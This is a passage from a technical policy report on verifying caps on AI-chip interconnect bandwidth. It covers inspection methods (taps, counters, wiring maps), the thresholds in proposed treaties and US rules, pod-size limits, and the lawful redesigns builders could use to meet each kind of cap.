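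Pairing the most distant chips is a harder test, but it requires knowing the network's layout. *Network Partitioning and Avoidable Contention* ran this test on IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputers, whose torus layout has a known bisection. Each node exchanged 134 MB messages with a partner as many links away as possible, over 26 rounds after a warm-up. The results matched the predictions almost perfectly. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues could calculate such pairings for random networks of up to 1,024 nodes on a computer with 32 GB of memory, while an earlier method for finding difficult traffic patterns stopped at 128 nodes.

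The network benchmark b_eff is unsuitable because it includes messages so small that its results depend on delay as well as capacity. It averages the bandwidth of ring and random patterns over 21 message sizes, starting at one byte. In *Optimal Low-Latency Network Topologies for Cluster Performance Enhancement* (2019), b_eff results on small clusters rose as the average path got shorter, except on the torus, where static routing caused congestion.

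The inspector also needs a source of traffic. The operator's own chips run the operator's software, which could make them send traffic more slowly than they are able to. Test equipment may avoid this problem. According to Converge Digest's *VIAVI Launches Ultra Ethernet Transport Validation Platform*, VIAVI now sells a system that tests an AI network without GPUs and under several methods of spreading traffic over paths. An inspector could plug in such equipment in place of some chips, though replacing a thousand would be a lot of work.

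### Installed, configured and carried

"Bandwidth" in an inspection report can mean any of three quantities. Installed capacity is what the hardware could carry with every port running at its top rate. Configured capacity is what the current settings allow, and carried traffic is what the chips send.

The first two can differ by a large factor, depending on settings. AMD's Pensando Salina, a processor for network cards, has two physical ports. The operator can run them as two connections of 400 Gb/s or four of 25 Gb/s, for a total of either 800 or 100 Gb/s. Software can also block traffic between chips. TechIntelPro's *Netris Extends AI Network Automation to NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* (2026) describes a product that can isolate anything from a whole rack-scale cluster down to one chip in a server. An operator could therefore set a hall's configured bisection bandwidth to zero without removing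 any cables.

In a network with optical circuit switches, even the connections between racks depend on settings. These switches redirect light from one fibre to another without reading the data, so they can change which racks are directly connected while the cables stay plugged in. Suppose there are 16 racks of 64 chips, and each rack has 32 outgoing links of 50 GB/s, one to each of 32 optical switches. If all the switches join the racks into the same eight pairs, the bisection bandwidth is zero, because four pairs can go on each side of a cut with no links between the two sides. If 30 of the switches instead spread the links evenly, every rack has two links to each of the other 15. Then 128 links connect any two groups of eight racks, and the bisection bandwidth is 6.4 TB/s.

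A fast enough switch could keep changing which racks are paired, so that each rack spends a fifteenth of its time connected to each of the others. At any moment, the racks can be divided into two groups of eight with no links between them, so the instantaneous bisection bandwidth is always zero. But that division changes with the pairs. Averaged over a full cycle, about 6.8 TB/s can cross any fixed division into two groups of eight, minus what is lost during switching. A cap on such a network would have to fix the division first and then average the bandwidth across it over time.

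How close a real network could come to that average depends on more than the optics. According to *Understanding the Throughput Bounds of Reconfigurable Datacenter Networks* (2024), designers usually try to reduce either the time lost in switching or the capacity lost when data travel through intermediate stops. The paper leaves for future work the protocols needed to reach the ideal throughput.

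### Link taps and traffic counters

A tap copies the signal on a link. On optical fibre, it can be a passive splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light to the inspector's equipment. An Ethernet link sends a continuous signal even when it has no data, so a tap can reveal the link's configured rate as well as its traffic, but not whether the port could run faster.

How much traffic an inspector can record depends on where the tap is. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a large model exchange only about 0.77 Gb/s with the outside world. Their 256 network links, at 400 Gb/s each way, can carry 204.8 Tb/s in both directions combined, over 250,000 times as much. Recording all traffic at the building's edge therefore looks cheap, at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Inside the building, Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link between units of this size but recording only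 one randomly chosen link at a time. A 0.01% sample of the 204.8 Tb/s would still be about 20 Gb/s.

The links that matter most for per-chip and aggregate bandwidth are the hardest to tap. Many of the fastest run over copper, and a passive splitter can't divide a copper link's signal. Cankaya expects that copper taps would require help from the makers of switches or signal repeaters and take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Google's optical TPU links have little light to spare for a splitter. Since a pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without sending any traffic through a tap at its edge.

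Taps can also protect the operator's secrets. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator keeps the data, and a device at the edge of the data centre gives the inspector only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Both sides can record when each hash arrived. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

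Hashes help show what crossed the boundary. An inspector checking a cap on carried traffic needs less than that, only the amount. Hashes aren't enough to check a cap on capacity, because the inspector has to know how much could have crossed.

An inspector can measure traffic simply, because network cards and switches already count the bytes they send and receive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, read these counters every 15 seconds on a two-server prototype, where training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s over a link that can carry 12.5 GB/s each way. An inspector who took this traffic as the link's capacity would have underestimated it by a factor of four to six.

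A running total counts every byte sent between readings but doesn't record peaks. One second at 12.5 GB/s followed by 14 idle seconds appears as an average of 0.83 GB/s. An inspector could therefore use it to check a limit on average traffic, such as the one-minute average suggested in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, but not a limit on the peak rate. The more serious weakness is that the operator controlled the prototype's entire measurement chain, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable".

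Stock exchanges already use devices that copy and timestamp traffic at high speed, but taps for AI verification are less mature. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototypes by two groups, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. The edge device of Cankaya and colleagues is still a specification, and a small team is expected to need a few months to develop a demonstration. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya presents the larger system as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat taps as one of six possible layers of verification. The open challenges they list include designing suitable taps, analyzing the captured data and building trusted clusters for that analysis.

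Cankaya still has doubts, including whether the split leaves enough light. Diverting even 10% of the light weakens the signal by about 0.5 decibels, which Cankaya expects to cause measurably more link failures across a large fleet.

### Inspecting a hall of 1,024 chips

Suppose an operator declares a hall with 16 racks of 64 chips. Each chip has 500 GB/s of bandwidth over fast links inside the rack and one 50 GB/s network port, and performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The 64 network ports in each rack connect to a 128-port switch, and 32 cables run from that switch to the centre of the hall, where four more 128-port switches connect the racks. The inspector gets access in four steps and can work out the following one-way figures.

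| Unit | Chip sample | Port count | Test run | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip bandwidth, fast links | 460–500 GB/s | Same | Same | Same |
| Bytes per 1,000 operations, fast links | 0.46–0.67 | Same | Same | Same |
| Aggregate bandwidth of a rack | No figure | 29.4–32 TB/s | Same | Same |
| Bisection bandwidth of the hall | No figure | 0–12.8 TB/s | 5.5–12.8 TB/s | 12.8 TB/s |

The inspector draws 60 chips at random and finds 40 fast lanes at 100 Gb/s on each, a total of 500 GB/s per chip. The chips reach 460 GB/s in a transfer test and 750 trillion operations per second in a calculation test. If the declared 1,000 trillion is a true maximum, the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed is between 460/1,000 and 500/750.

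The ranges hold only if the lanes have no faster setting and the other 964 chips match the sampled ones. If 5% of the chips had extra links, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including one. If only eight did, the chance would be 38%, but eight such chips would hardly change what the hall can train.

In the port count, the inspector finds 64 chips in every rack and sees that all the fast links are copper and end at switches in the same rack. The aggregate bandwidth per rack is therefore 32 TB/s by the lane count, or 29.4 TB/s by the transfer test.

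The inspector counts 512 cables between the racks and the central switches. Any eight of the 16 racks have 256 of them, so at most 12.8 TB/s can cross between one half of the racks and the other. But the actual bandwidth could be zero, because two of the central switches might serve only racks 1 to 8 and the other two only racks 9 to 16. That layout would have the same number of cables, and all the ports would still be full.

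In an all-to-all test run on all 1,024 chips, each chip sends 20 GB/s to the 960 chips in other racks, or about 21 MB/s to each. Any split into equal halves has 512 × 512 pairs of chips across it, so the bisection bandwidth is at least 5.5 TB/s. Even a perfect test would have shown only 6.8 TB/s, because the 32 cables leaving each rack fill up before the links across the split with the least bandwidth do.

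Whether these measurements are enough depends on the cap. The port count, if complete, would be enough to show compliance with a cap of 15 TB/s, and the test would be enough to show a violation of a cap of 5 TB/s. Neither would settle the question for a cap of 10 TB/s, so the inspector would have to see the wiring.

The wiring map shows eight cables from every rack to each central switch, so the network is a regular fat tree with 2:1 oversubscription and a bisection bandwidth of 12.8 TB/s. The inspector can trace all 512 cables to check the map, but should also look for cables that leave the hall, since the 1,024 chips might be part of a larger machine. Each rack switch also has 32 empty ports. After the visit, the operator could add four central switches and use these ports to double the bisection bandwidth to 25.6 TB/s, so the inspector would want to seal them.

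Missing a few cables matters little at this scale, because each adds at most 50 GB/s, or 0.4% of the total. It would matter a lot under a cap of 0.1 TB/s, which two cables could use up.

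## Where would proposed treaties place a bandwidth limit?

One of many proposed ways to verify an AI agreement is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a pod, a small group of chips joined by fast links. This inter-pod bandwidth is a fifth candidate unit. It resembles bisection bandwidth, but the rule specifies the cut, so nobody has to search for the one with the least bandwidth. The limits suggested so far are 1 and 8 megabits per second. Other proposals use bandwidth only to decide which chips count as one cluster, and their thresholds are thousands of times higher.

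### The fixed set

In a 2024 report on export controls for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea and called such a group a "fixed set". When BIS removed the bandwidth condition from its chip rule in October 2023, it also asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large models. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, BIS added that it could exempt chips with such features from the controls.

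*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set would work. Each chip is allowed to exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod, and the pod's connection to the outside is very slow. Secure hardware checks the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect an unauthorised change. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a replacement looks like an unauthorised chip, so repairs are awkward. The paper lists secure replacement as an open problem.

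They also describe an adjustable version, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. A regulator could then raise or lower the number of chips that may connect, or their total bandwidth. CNAS calls a similar idea "bandwidth bottlenecking" and suggests that the exporter could update the limit as training methods change.

One advantage of a limit at the edge of a pod is that the equipment there can enforce it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them. A server's main processor may not have information about the cluster's layout either, so no single component could check whether the cluster complied with a cap on bisection bandwidth.

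A limit on every pod also limits the bisection bandwidth of the whole cluster. Suppose a cluster has 800 pods of 128 chips, and each pod can send 125 KB/s. Any 400 pods can then send the other 400 at most 50 MB/s. That is less than a millionth of the 79 TB/s that van Berkel's method gave for training a dense model on 100,000 H100s.

A cap on bisection bandwidth doesn't limit the pods in the same way. A cluster split into two unconnected halves would satisfy any such cap, and each half of this cluster could still train a very large model.

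### How Scher and Thiergart arrive at 1 Mbit/s

Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set to chips that are already in use. They would put special network equipment at the edge of each pod, with a physical switch between a normal setting, such as 400 Gbit/s, and a slow one of about 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or through security cameras without learning anything about the model or its code. Ordinary slow cables wouldn't limit bandwidth enough, because even basic Ethernet usually carries at least 1 Gbit/s.

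The example uses Llama 3.1 405B and a pod of 128 H100s, the number Meta used for each copy of the model. The limit then has to be above the rate needed to serve the model to users and well below the rate needed to train it.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering a pod that serves the model | 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits | 85 KB/s |
| Gradients in ordinary training | 812 GB every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s each way |
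| Gradients in low-communication training | 8.12 GB every 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s each way |
| Suggested limit | About a hundredth of the previous rate | 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s, each way |

The first row uses 17 bits per token because 17 bits can distinguish 131,072 tokens, enough for the model's vocabulary of 128,000. The rate of 40,000 tokens per second is Meta's figure of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 H100s, scaled up to 128 H100s. This rate is for reading text. Writing is slower and sends about 17 KB/s out of the pod.

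The 812 GB in the second row is the size of one full set of gradients at 16 bits each, and 6.2 seconds is the time Meta's chips took for one update. The third row is based on the assumption that better methods make exchanges a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent. The evidence for both factors is limited. Researchers had shown the reduction in size only for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and the best evidence for less frequent exchanges came from models of up to about a billion parameters. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two factors anyway and call the result a large source of error.

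At the suggested limit, each reduced exchange would take 18 hours, compared with about ten minutes of calculation between exchanges, so the training run would take roughly 100 times as long. Exchanging a full set of gradients would take 75 days.

Scher and Thiergart also check pipeline parallelism, in which pods would exchange activations instead of gradients. If the model represents each token by 5,000 values of 16 bits, a 125 KB/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. A hundredfold improvement would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, but Meta's run processed about 2.6 million per second.

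Loading the model into a pod would also take 75 days, since the model is as large as a full set of its gradients. Without exceptions, the limit would make the chips unusable, so Scher and Thiergart suggest switching to the faster setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

Loading 812 GB every 48 hours under this exception would average 4.7 MB/s, or 38 times the limit, so an agreement would need separate rules for these transfers. Loading a model only sends data into the pod, while training also has to send data out, so the exception could apply to incoming data alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first copying the model to a server that the inspecting side trusts, which would check the data before sending it on.

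The suggested limit is only about 1.5 times the rate needed for serving, and newer hardware probably needs more than the limit allows. For DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a chip handles up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips would then need 1.4 MB/s, about 11 times the 2024 limit.

Faster serving also narrows the gap between training and serving bandwidth, on which the approach depends. DeepSeek-R1's gradients take up 1.34 TB, so exchanging them every ten seconds requires 134 GB/s each way. If better methods again cut this by a factor of 10,000, training would need 13.4 MB/s, about nine times as much as serving, compared with about 150 times in Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama. All of these rates are rough, and compressing the text would widen the gap again, but a limit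 based on a 2024 model would need regular revision.

### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server prototype, published in July 2026, had two A100s in each server and measured the traffic of training and serving. The project isn't entirely independent of Scher and Thiergart's proposal, since Scher supervised it.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text generation with Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
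| Image generation with Stable Diffusion XL | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Training of Llama 3.1 8B or a small mixture-of-experts model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training of Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

In this test, generating images and video needed far less bandwidth than training, although one worry about inter-pod limits had been that they would need too much. Images needed about 70 times as much as text. Video needed less than images because each clip took so long to generate that there was little data to send.

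The low-communication run exchanged data every 500 updates, which reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring software still detected the run easily, because the bursts were far above anything seen in text or image generation.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 MB/s as an alarm threshold and as a possible hard limit. This is eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s, though the two are easy to confuse. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, low-communication training would take about 13 times as long under a hard limit of 1 MB/s, compared with 100 times as long at 1 Mbit/s. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would also be slightly too low for the 72-chip DeepSeek-R1 pod.

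A second alarm goes off if more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s. Image generation at a steady 700 KB/s would set it off after about 48 minutes. The measured traffic came in bursts, so the alarm may not have gone off in the test, but a busy image service could trigger it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't consider the prototype ready for use. They caution that the test had only four chips, that the models were small enough to fit on one or two of them, and that the workloads used few of the kinds of parallelism found in large systems. The links between chips inside each server were about 20 times slower than in a typical training cluster. They expect similar results on better hardware, which is plausible because the gap between gradient and text traffic comes mostly from gradients being much larger than text. But this small test can't show how much traffic leaves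 a real pod of 128 chips.

The monitoring covered only the main network link and the connections inside the servers, and it ran only in software, which the operator could falsify. In 2026, Amodo, a company working on verification hardware, built a related prototype that enforces the limit with separate network processors, which at least moves enforcement off the server's main processor.

The caveat about reinforcement learning is more fundamental. Here, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the work is generating text, which an inter-pod limit permits by design. But the pods generating the answers need updated copies of the model, and a full copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes 75 days to load at 125 KB/s. How much the limit slows reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the copies need updating and how small the updates can be. Nobody seems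 to have measured this under a limit. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about models that learn mainly from text generated by other models.

### Bandwidth as part of a definition

Some proposals use bandwidth to decide what counts as a cluster. The owner of a machine that exceeds the threshold may have to register or report it, but exceeding the threshold isn't a violation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s. It counts chips together if they meet any of three conditions:

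- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their separate servers is more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to work together.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building form a covered cluster even if no cable connects them. The bandwidth condition therefore matters mainly for chips in different places, when nobody can show that they are working together.

*Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which has a parallel treaty text, explains that the threshold of 16 H100s fits the treaty's limits on training. The draft agreement requires monitoring of new training runs above 10²² operations and forbids those above 10²⁴. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

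The draft agreement sets the limit at 25 Gbit/s because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rules by accident. That reason applies to a single connection, but the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the servers. Many homes have 1 Gbit/s connections, and a hundred computers with such connections could add up to 100 Gbit/s. The agreement should specify whether 25 Gbit/s applies to each connection or to the total and, if it is the total, which computers to include.

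In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft, found a more serious weakness in it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of training spread over many small groups of chips with slow connections. The draft already forbade this because the groups would be working together, but each group was too small to need registration, so inspectors might not have been able to prove a violation.

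MIRI responded by leaving the bandwidth threshold at 25 Gbit/s and adding one for memory. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory threshold makes a large difference for chips with a lot of memory but little computing speed. If the limit depended only on computing speed, an owner could have 107 of NVIDIA's H20s without registering them. Under the memory threshold, the owner can have only 13, because each H20 has 96 GB.

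MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret training run of this kind and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs than anyone has tried, so they are uncertain. *Article II*, the parallel treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same 25 Gbit/s threshold in its definition but no memory threshold.

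The United States used bandwidth in a similar way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s. In September 2024, BIS proposed a reporting rule that would have raised the bandwidth threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-data-centre condition. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and neither definition is in force.

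Both American definitions covered machines that were "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast enough connection to B, and B has one to C, then all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C aren't directly connected. An official could find the clusters by ignoring every connection below the threshold and checking which machines still have a path between them. Adding more slow connections never creates a cluster under these definitions, but it could matter under the draft agreement, which uses a total.

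The American definitions also had a much higher size threshold than the draft agreement. They applied to machines that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or about 50,000 using 8-bit numbers. The draft agreement's threshold is 16 H100s.

### The numbers on one scale

The table converts all the proposed figures to megabytes per second in one direction and adds the estimated needs for comparison. The three definitions don't specify a direction, so the table assumes their figures are one-way.

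| Figure | MB/s | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Llama 3.1 405B on 128 H100s | 0.085 | Estimated need |
| **Scher and Thiergart, 1 Mbit/s** | **0.125** | Limit on a pod |
| **Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s** | **1** | Limit on a server |
| Serving DeepSeek-R1 on 72 chips | 1.4 | Estimated need |
| Low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B | 13.1 | Estimated need |
| **Draft agreement, 25 Gbit/s** | **3,125** | Definition of a cluster |
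| **Executive Order 14110, 100 Gbit/s** | **12,500** | Definition of a cluster |
| **Proposed US rule, 300 Gbit/s** | **37,500** | Definition of a cluster |
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, per pod | 131,000 | Estimated need |

The highest proposed figure is 300,000 times the lowest, mainly because the figures serve different purposes. A limit has to be low enough to make training impractical even with the best low-communication methods, while a definition only has to separate data-centre networks from ordinary internet connections. If the draft agreement used 1 Mbit/s instead of 25 Gbit/s, almost any two computers on the internet could count as connected.

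The figures also depend on the kind of training they were meant to cover. The thresholds in all three definitions are below the 131 GB/s that ordinary training needs, but far above the 13.1 MB/s estimated for low-communication training. The draft agreement's threshold is about 240 times the latter, so its bandwidth condition would miss a low-communication run, and inspectors would have to rely on the condition about chips working together.

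The two limits differ more per chip than they appear to in the table because they apply to groups of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s for 128 chips allows about 1 KB/s per chip. The prototype's limit of 1 MB/s for two chips allows 500 KB/s per chip, or 512 times as much. A limit on inter-pod bandwidth is therefore hard to interpret unless it also specifies the size of the pod.

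Limits this low simplify the mapping part of an inspection, because an inspector needs only a complete list of the connections that leave each pod, not a wiring map of the whole hall. But completeness becomes harder to ensure, since missing even one connection would be serious. A single 50 GB/s network cable carries 400,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit, though it added only 0.4% to the bisection bandwidth in the earlier example of a 1,024-chip hall.

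### How large can a pod be?

An inter-pod limit has no effect on training that fits inside one pod. The next table shows how long several possible pods would each take to train a model without exchanging gradients with the outside. It again assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which favours the trainer. The last column is based on the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

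| Pod | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 76 years |
| 128 H100s | 3 months | 9.5 years |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack, 72 chips | 18 days | 1.9 years |
| Google Ironwood pod, 9,216 chips | 13 hours | 3 weeks |

Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s is too small for a training run as large as Meta's. But it could reach the draft agreement's limit for new models in three months. The agreement also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, which the same pod could reach in nine days. A limit on bandwidth between pods would not prevent either violation, because each requires only one pod.

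Counting chips is also a poor way to limit the size of a pod. The Rubin rack has just over half as many chips as the pod of 128 H100s but would train a model about five times as fast. If an agreement defined a pod as the manufacturer's scale-up domain, an Ironwood pod could match Meta's run in three weeks. A limit on the pod's total computing speed would treat different chips more consistently, and a memory limit like MIRI's would restrict the size of the model that the pod could train.

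O'Gara and colleagues list both pod size and external bandwidth as open questions. All of these limits depend on the pod having no other way to communicate, so an agreement would need physical security and inspections to deal with evasion.

An agreement would have to limit a pod to about 32 H100s to keep it from reaching 10²⁴ operations within a year. That is enough to serve Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta runs on 16. But Scher and Thiergart chose 128 partly because larger pods can serve a model more efficiently, and many current serving systems use dozens or hundreds of chips. The parties would probably need more chips to serve the same number of users with pods of 32, but if they allowed pods of 128, they would need some other way to check for training inside each pod.

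## How would builders adapt to each cap, and would a ratio work better?

If an agreement limited pods to 32 chips, operators would have a reason to buy more powerful chips. Other caps would also encourage builders to improve whatever isn't measured. Some of these lawful changes still leave a machine slower at training, some make it faster, and a few change only how the maker counts. A ratio of bandwidth to computing speed has the same problem, because a builder can meet a maximum ratio by adding computing power.

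### Lawful ways to meet each cap

Suppose a law caps each chip's link bandwidth at 900 GB/s, counting both directions, and a maker sells a chip with 1,800 GB/s. The maker could slow the links, as NVIDIA did with the A800 and H800. It could also comply by selling twice as many chips, each with half the computing speed and half the bandwidth. Total compute and total bandwidth would stay the same, and so would the time for an all-to-all of a fixed number of tokens on a non-blocking network. But training would lose some speed because the all-reduces in tensor parallelism would take about twice as long. Their speed depends on each chip's own links, however many chips share the work.

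Changing how chips are counted would cost builders nothing. The B200 has 1,800 GB/s of links and two dies in one package, so if each die counts as a chip, each has 900 GB/s and complies. Makers have already shown some flexibility about what they count. In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Blackwell was named wrong" because each Blackwell GPU has two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. SemiAnalysis lists counting by die as the third rule of "Jensen math". The first two are quoting speeds with sparsity and counting bandwidth in both directions. Each rule changes a published figure by a factor of two on the same hardware.

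If the law counts packages, the maker has a reason to put more dies in each one. Unlike the change in counting, this would improve the machine itself. Traffic between dies in the same package doesn't use the capped links, so a package with four dies could train faster than one with two, and the maker could still declare 900 GB/s.

A cap on aggregate domain bandwidth encourages builders to make domains smaller. With chips of 3 TB/s each, a cap of 50 TB/s allows 16 chips in a domain instead of a rack of 72. This would slow a mixture-of-experts model whose experts no longer fit in one domain, as in the simulations by Tithi and colleagues. The builder could recover some of the speed by giving each chip more ports on the scale-out network. If those ports became nearly as fast as the links inside the domain, the builder would effectively have rebuilt the large domain. A law could prevent this by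 counting every link above a certain speed, whatever the maker calls it. The builder could also keep all 72 chips in one domain and limit each to about 690 GB/s, which might suit a model with many experts better.

Engineers trying to cut costs have already worked out a good response to a cap on bisection bandwidth. Hoefler and colleagues designed HammingMesh, a layout that puts chips on boards with cheap, fast links to their neighbours and joins the boards through switches along rows and columns. With square boards of a × a chips, its bisection bandwidth is 1/(2a) that of a non-blocking network, or an eighth for 4 × 4 boards. The table gives their simulation results for about 1,000 chips.

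| Layout | Network cost | All-to-all, share of link bandwidth | All-reduce, share of the theoretical best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking fat tree | $25.3 million | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| HammingMesh, 2 × 2 boards | $5.4 million | 25.4% | 98.3% |
| HammingMesh, 4 × 4 boards | $2.7 million | 11.3% | 98.4% |
| 2D torus | $2.5 million | 2.0% | 98.1% |

Under a bisection cap set at an eighth of the non-blocking value, a builder could therefore switch to 4 × 4 boards, save almost 90% of the network's cost and lose hardly any all-reduce speed. All-to-all communication across the whole cluster would run at about a ninth of its former rate. That would slow models whose experts are spread widely, but the builder could limit the slowdown by keeping each group of experts on a few neighbouring boards.

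Hoefler and colleagues also estimate how much bisection bandwidth a large run would use if it combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. On 16,384 chips with 50 GB/s each, the traffic would need at most 51.2 TB/s of the 410 TB/s in a non-blocking network. The same cap of an eighth would not affect that run.

Whether some other designs meet a bisection cap depends on how the cap defines bisection bandwidth. DeepSeek's separate network planes would have none if an official counted only the scale-out links, yet training on them was as fast as on a connected network.

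### From machine balance to a cap on the ratio

Engineers compared data rates with computing speeds long before there were AI chips. Callahan, Cocke and Kennedy wrote about the "balance" of a processor in 1988. In the mid-1990s McCalpin, in *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance*, measured it on a wide range of computers, using this definition:

balance = peak arithmetic operations per cycle ÷ sustained memory accesses per cycle

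Balance is the inverse of bandwidth per unit of compute, and it concerns memory instead of links between chips. A maximum on bandwidth per operation would therefore be a minimum on balance.

McCalpin used the sustained memory rate because programs often got only a small fraction of the peak rate, while arithmetic could run close to its peak. Makers rarely published sustained rates, so McCalpin measured them with a benchmark called STREAM. Computers with caches and shared memory typically delivered only 5–10% of the data needed to keep their arithmetic units busy. The speed of one ocean model on different machines correlated well with sustained memory bandwidth and poorly with a standard arithmetic benchmark.

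Those results are good evidence that bandwidth can limit a program and that a ratio helps to find out when. But the ratio doesn't measure how much work a machine can do, since a small workstation and a supercomputer can have the same ratio.

A legal ratio would also need exact rules for both halves. The US cluster-reporting rule proposed in 2024 settled two of them for computing speed. According to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, it left out sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Either choice can change the ratio by a factor of two. The proposal didn't choose a number format, and this matters at least as much:

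| Bytes per 1,000 operations, two-way | H100 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.91 | 0.75 | −18% |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.45 | 0.17 | −62% |

Suppose a law caps the ratio at 0.5 without naming a number format. An H100 is well over the limit at 16 bits but under it at 8 bits, so the maker could comply by quoting the chip's 8-bit speed. If the law specified 8 bits, a maker could add circuits for 8-bit arithmetic to raise the declared speed and lower the ratio, even if training made little use of them.

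With the format fixed at 16 bits, the maker could lower an H100's ratio from 0.91 to 0.5 by cutting its link bandwidth from 900 to about 495 GB/s, or by keeping the links and raising its computing speed from 989 to 1,800 trillion operations per second. The simulations by Tithi and colleagues suggest that the first change would make the chip somewhat worse for training and the second would make it better.

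The faster chips would spend more time waiting for data, so adding computing power without adding link bandwidth would bring diminishing returns. But a cap on the ratio of link bandwidth to compute wouldn't limit total computing power, because one H100 has the same ratio as 100,000 H100s on a non-blocking network.

A cap on the ratio can also forbid the weaker of two chips, which an exporter trying to limit a rival's training probably wouldn't want. The H20 has about 6 bytes of link bandwidth per thousand 16-bit operations because it has the H100's links but only 15% of its speed. A cap at the H100's ratio would forbid the H20 and allow Rubin, which is 27 times as fast as the H20.

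### Two rivals with equal computing power

The choice of unit can also decide who has to give something up. Suppose rival A has 100 chips, each with a computing speed of 4 and a link bandwidth of 2, in arbitrary units. Rival B has 400 chips, each with a computing speed of 1 and a link bandwidth of 1. Each rival has a total computing speed of 400 and has all its chips in one domain with a non-blocking network.

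| Unit | A | B | Example cap | Who is over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip link bandwidth | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth | 200 | 400 | 300 | B |
| Bisection bandwidth | 100 | 200 | 150 | B |
| Bandwidth per unit of compute | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | B |

Three of the four units restrict B, but they aren't independent evidence that B has the more dangerous machine. Aggregate bandwidth is the ratio multiplied by total compute, and the bisection bandwidth of a non-blocking network is half the aggregate, so these three units must rank two rivals with equal total compute in the same order.

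It also isn't clear which machine would train faster. If every chip holds a full copy of the model, A can sum the gradients in half the time B needs, because A's links are twice as fast. If each copy is instead spread over a quarter of the machine's chips (25 for A and 100 for B), each of B's chips has only a quarter as much data to sum as each of A's, so B finishes in half of A's time. B is also twice as fast at an all-to-all of a fixed number of tokens, because it has twice the total bandwidth.

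Both builders could redesign their machines to comply. Under the per-chip cap, A could replace each chip with two, each with a speed of 2 and a bandwidth of 1. If A's chips already contained two equal dies, A might only have to argue that a die is a chip. Under the aggregate cap, B could divide its machine into two domains of 200 chips. Under the bisection cap, B could remove a quarter of the capacity between the halves without changing any chip's own links.

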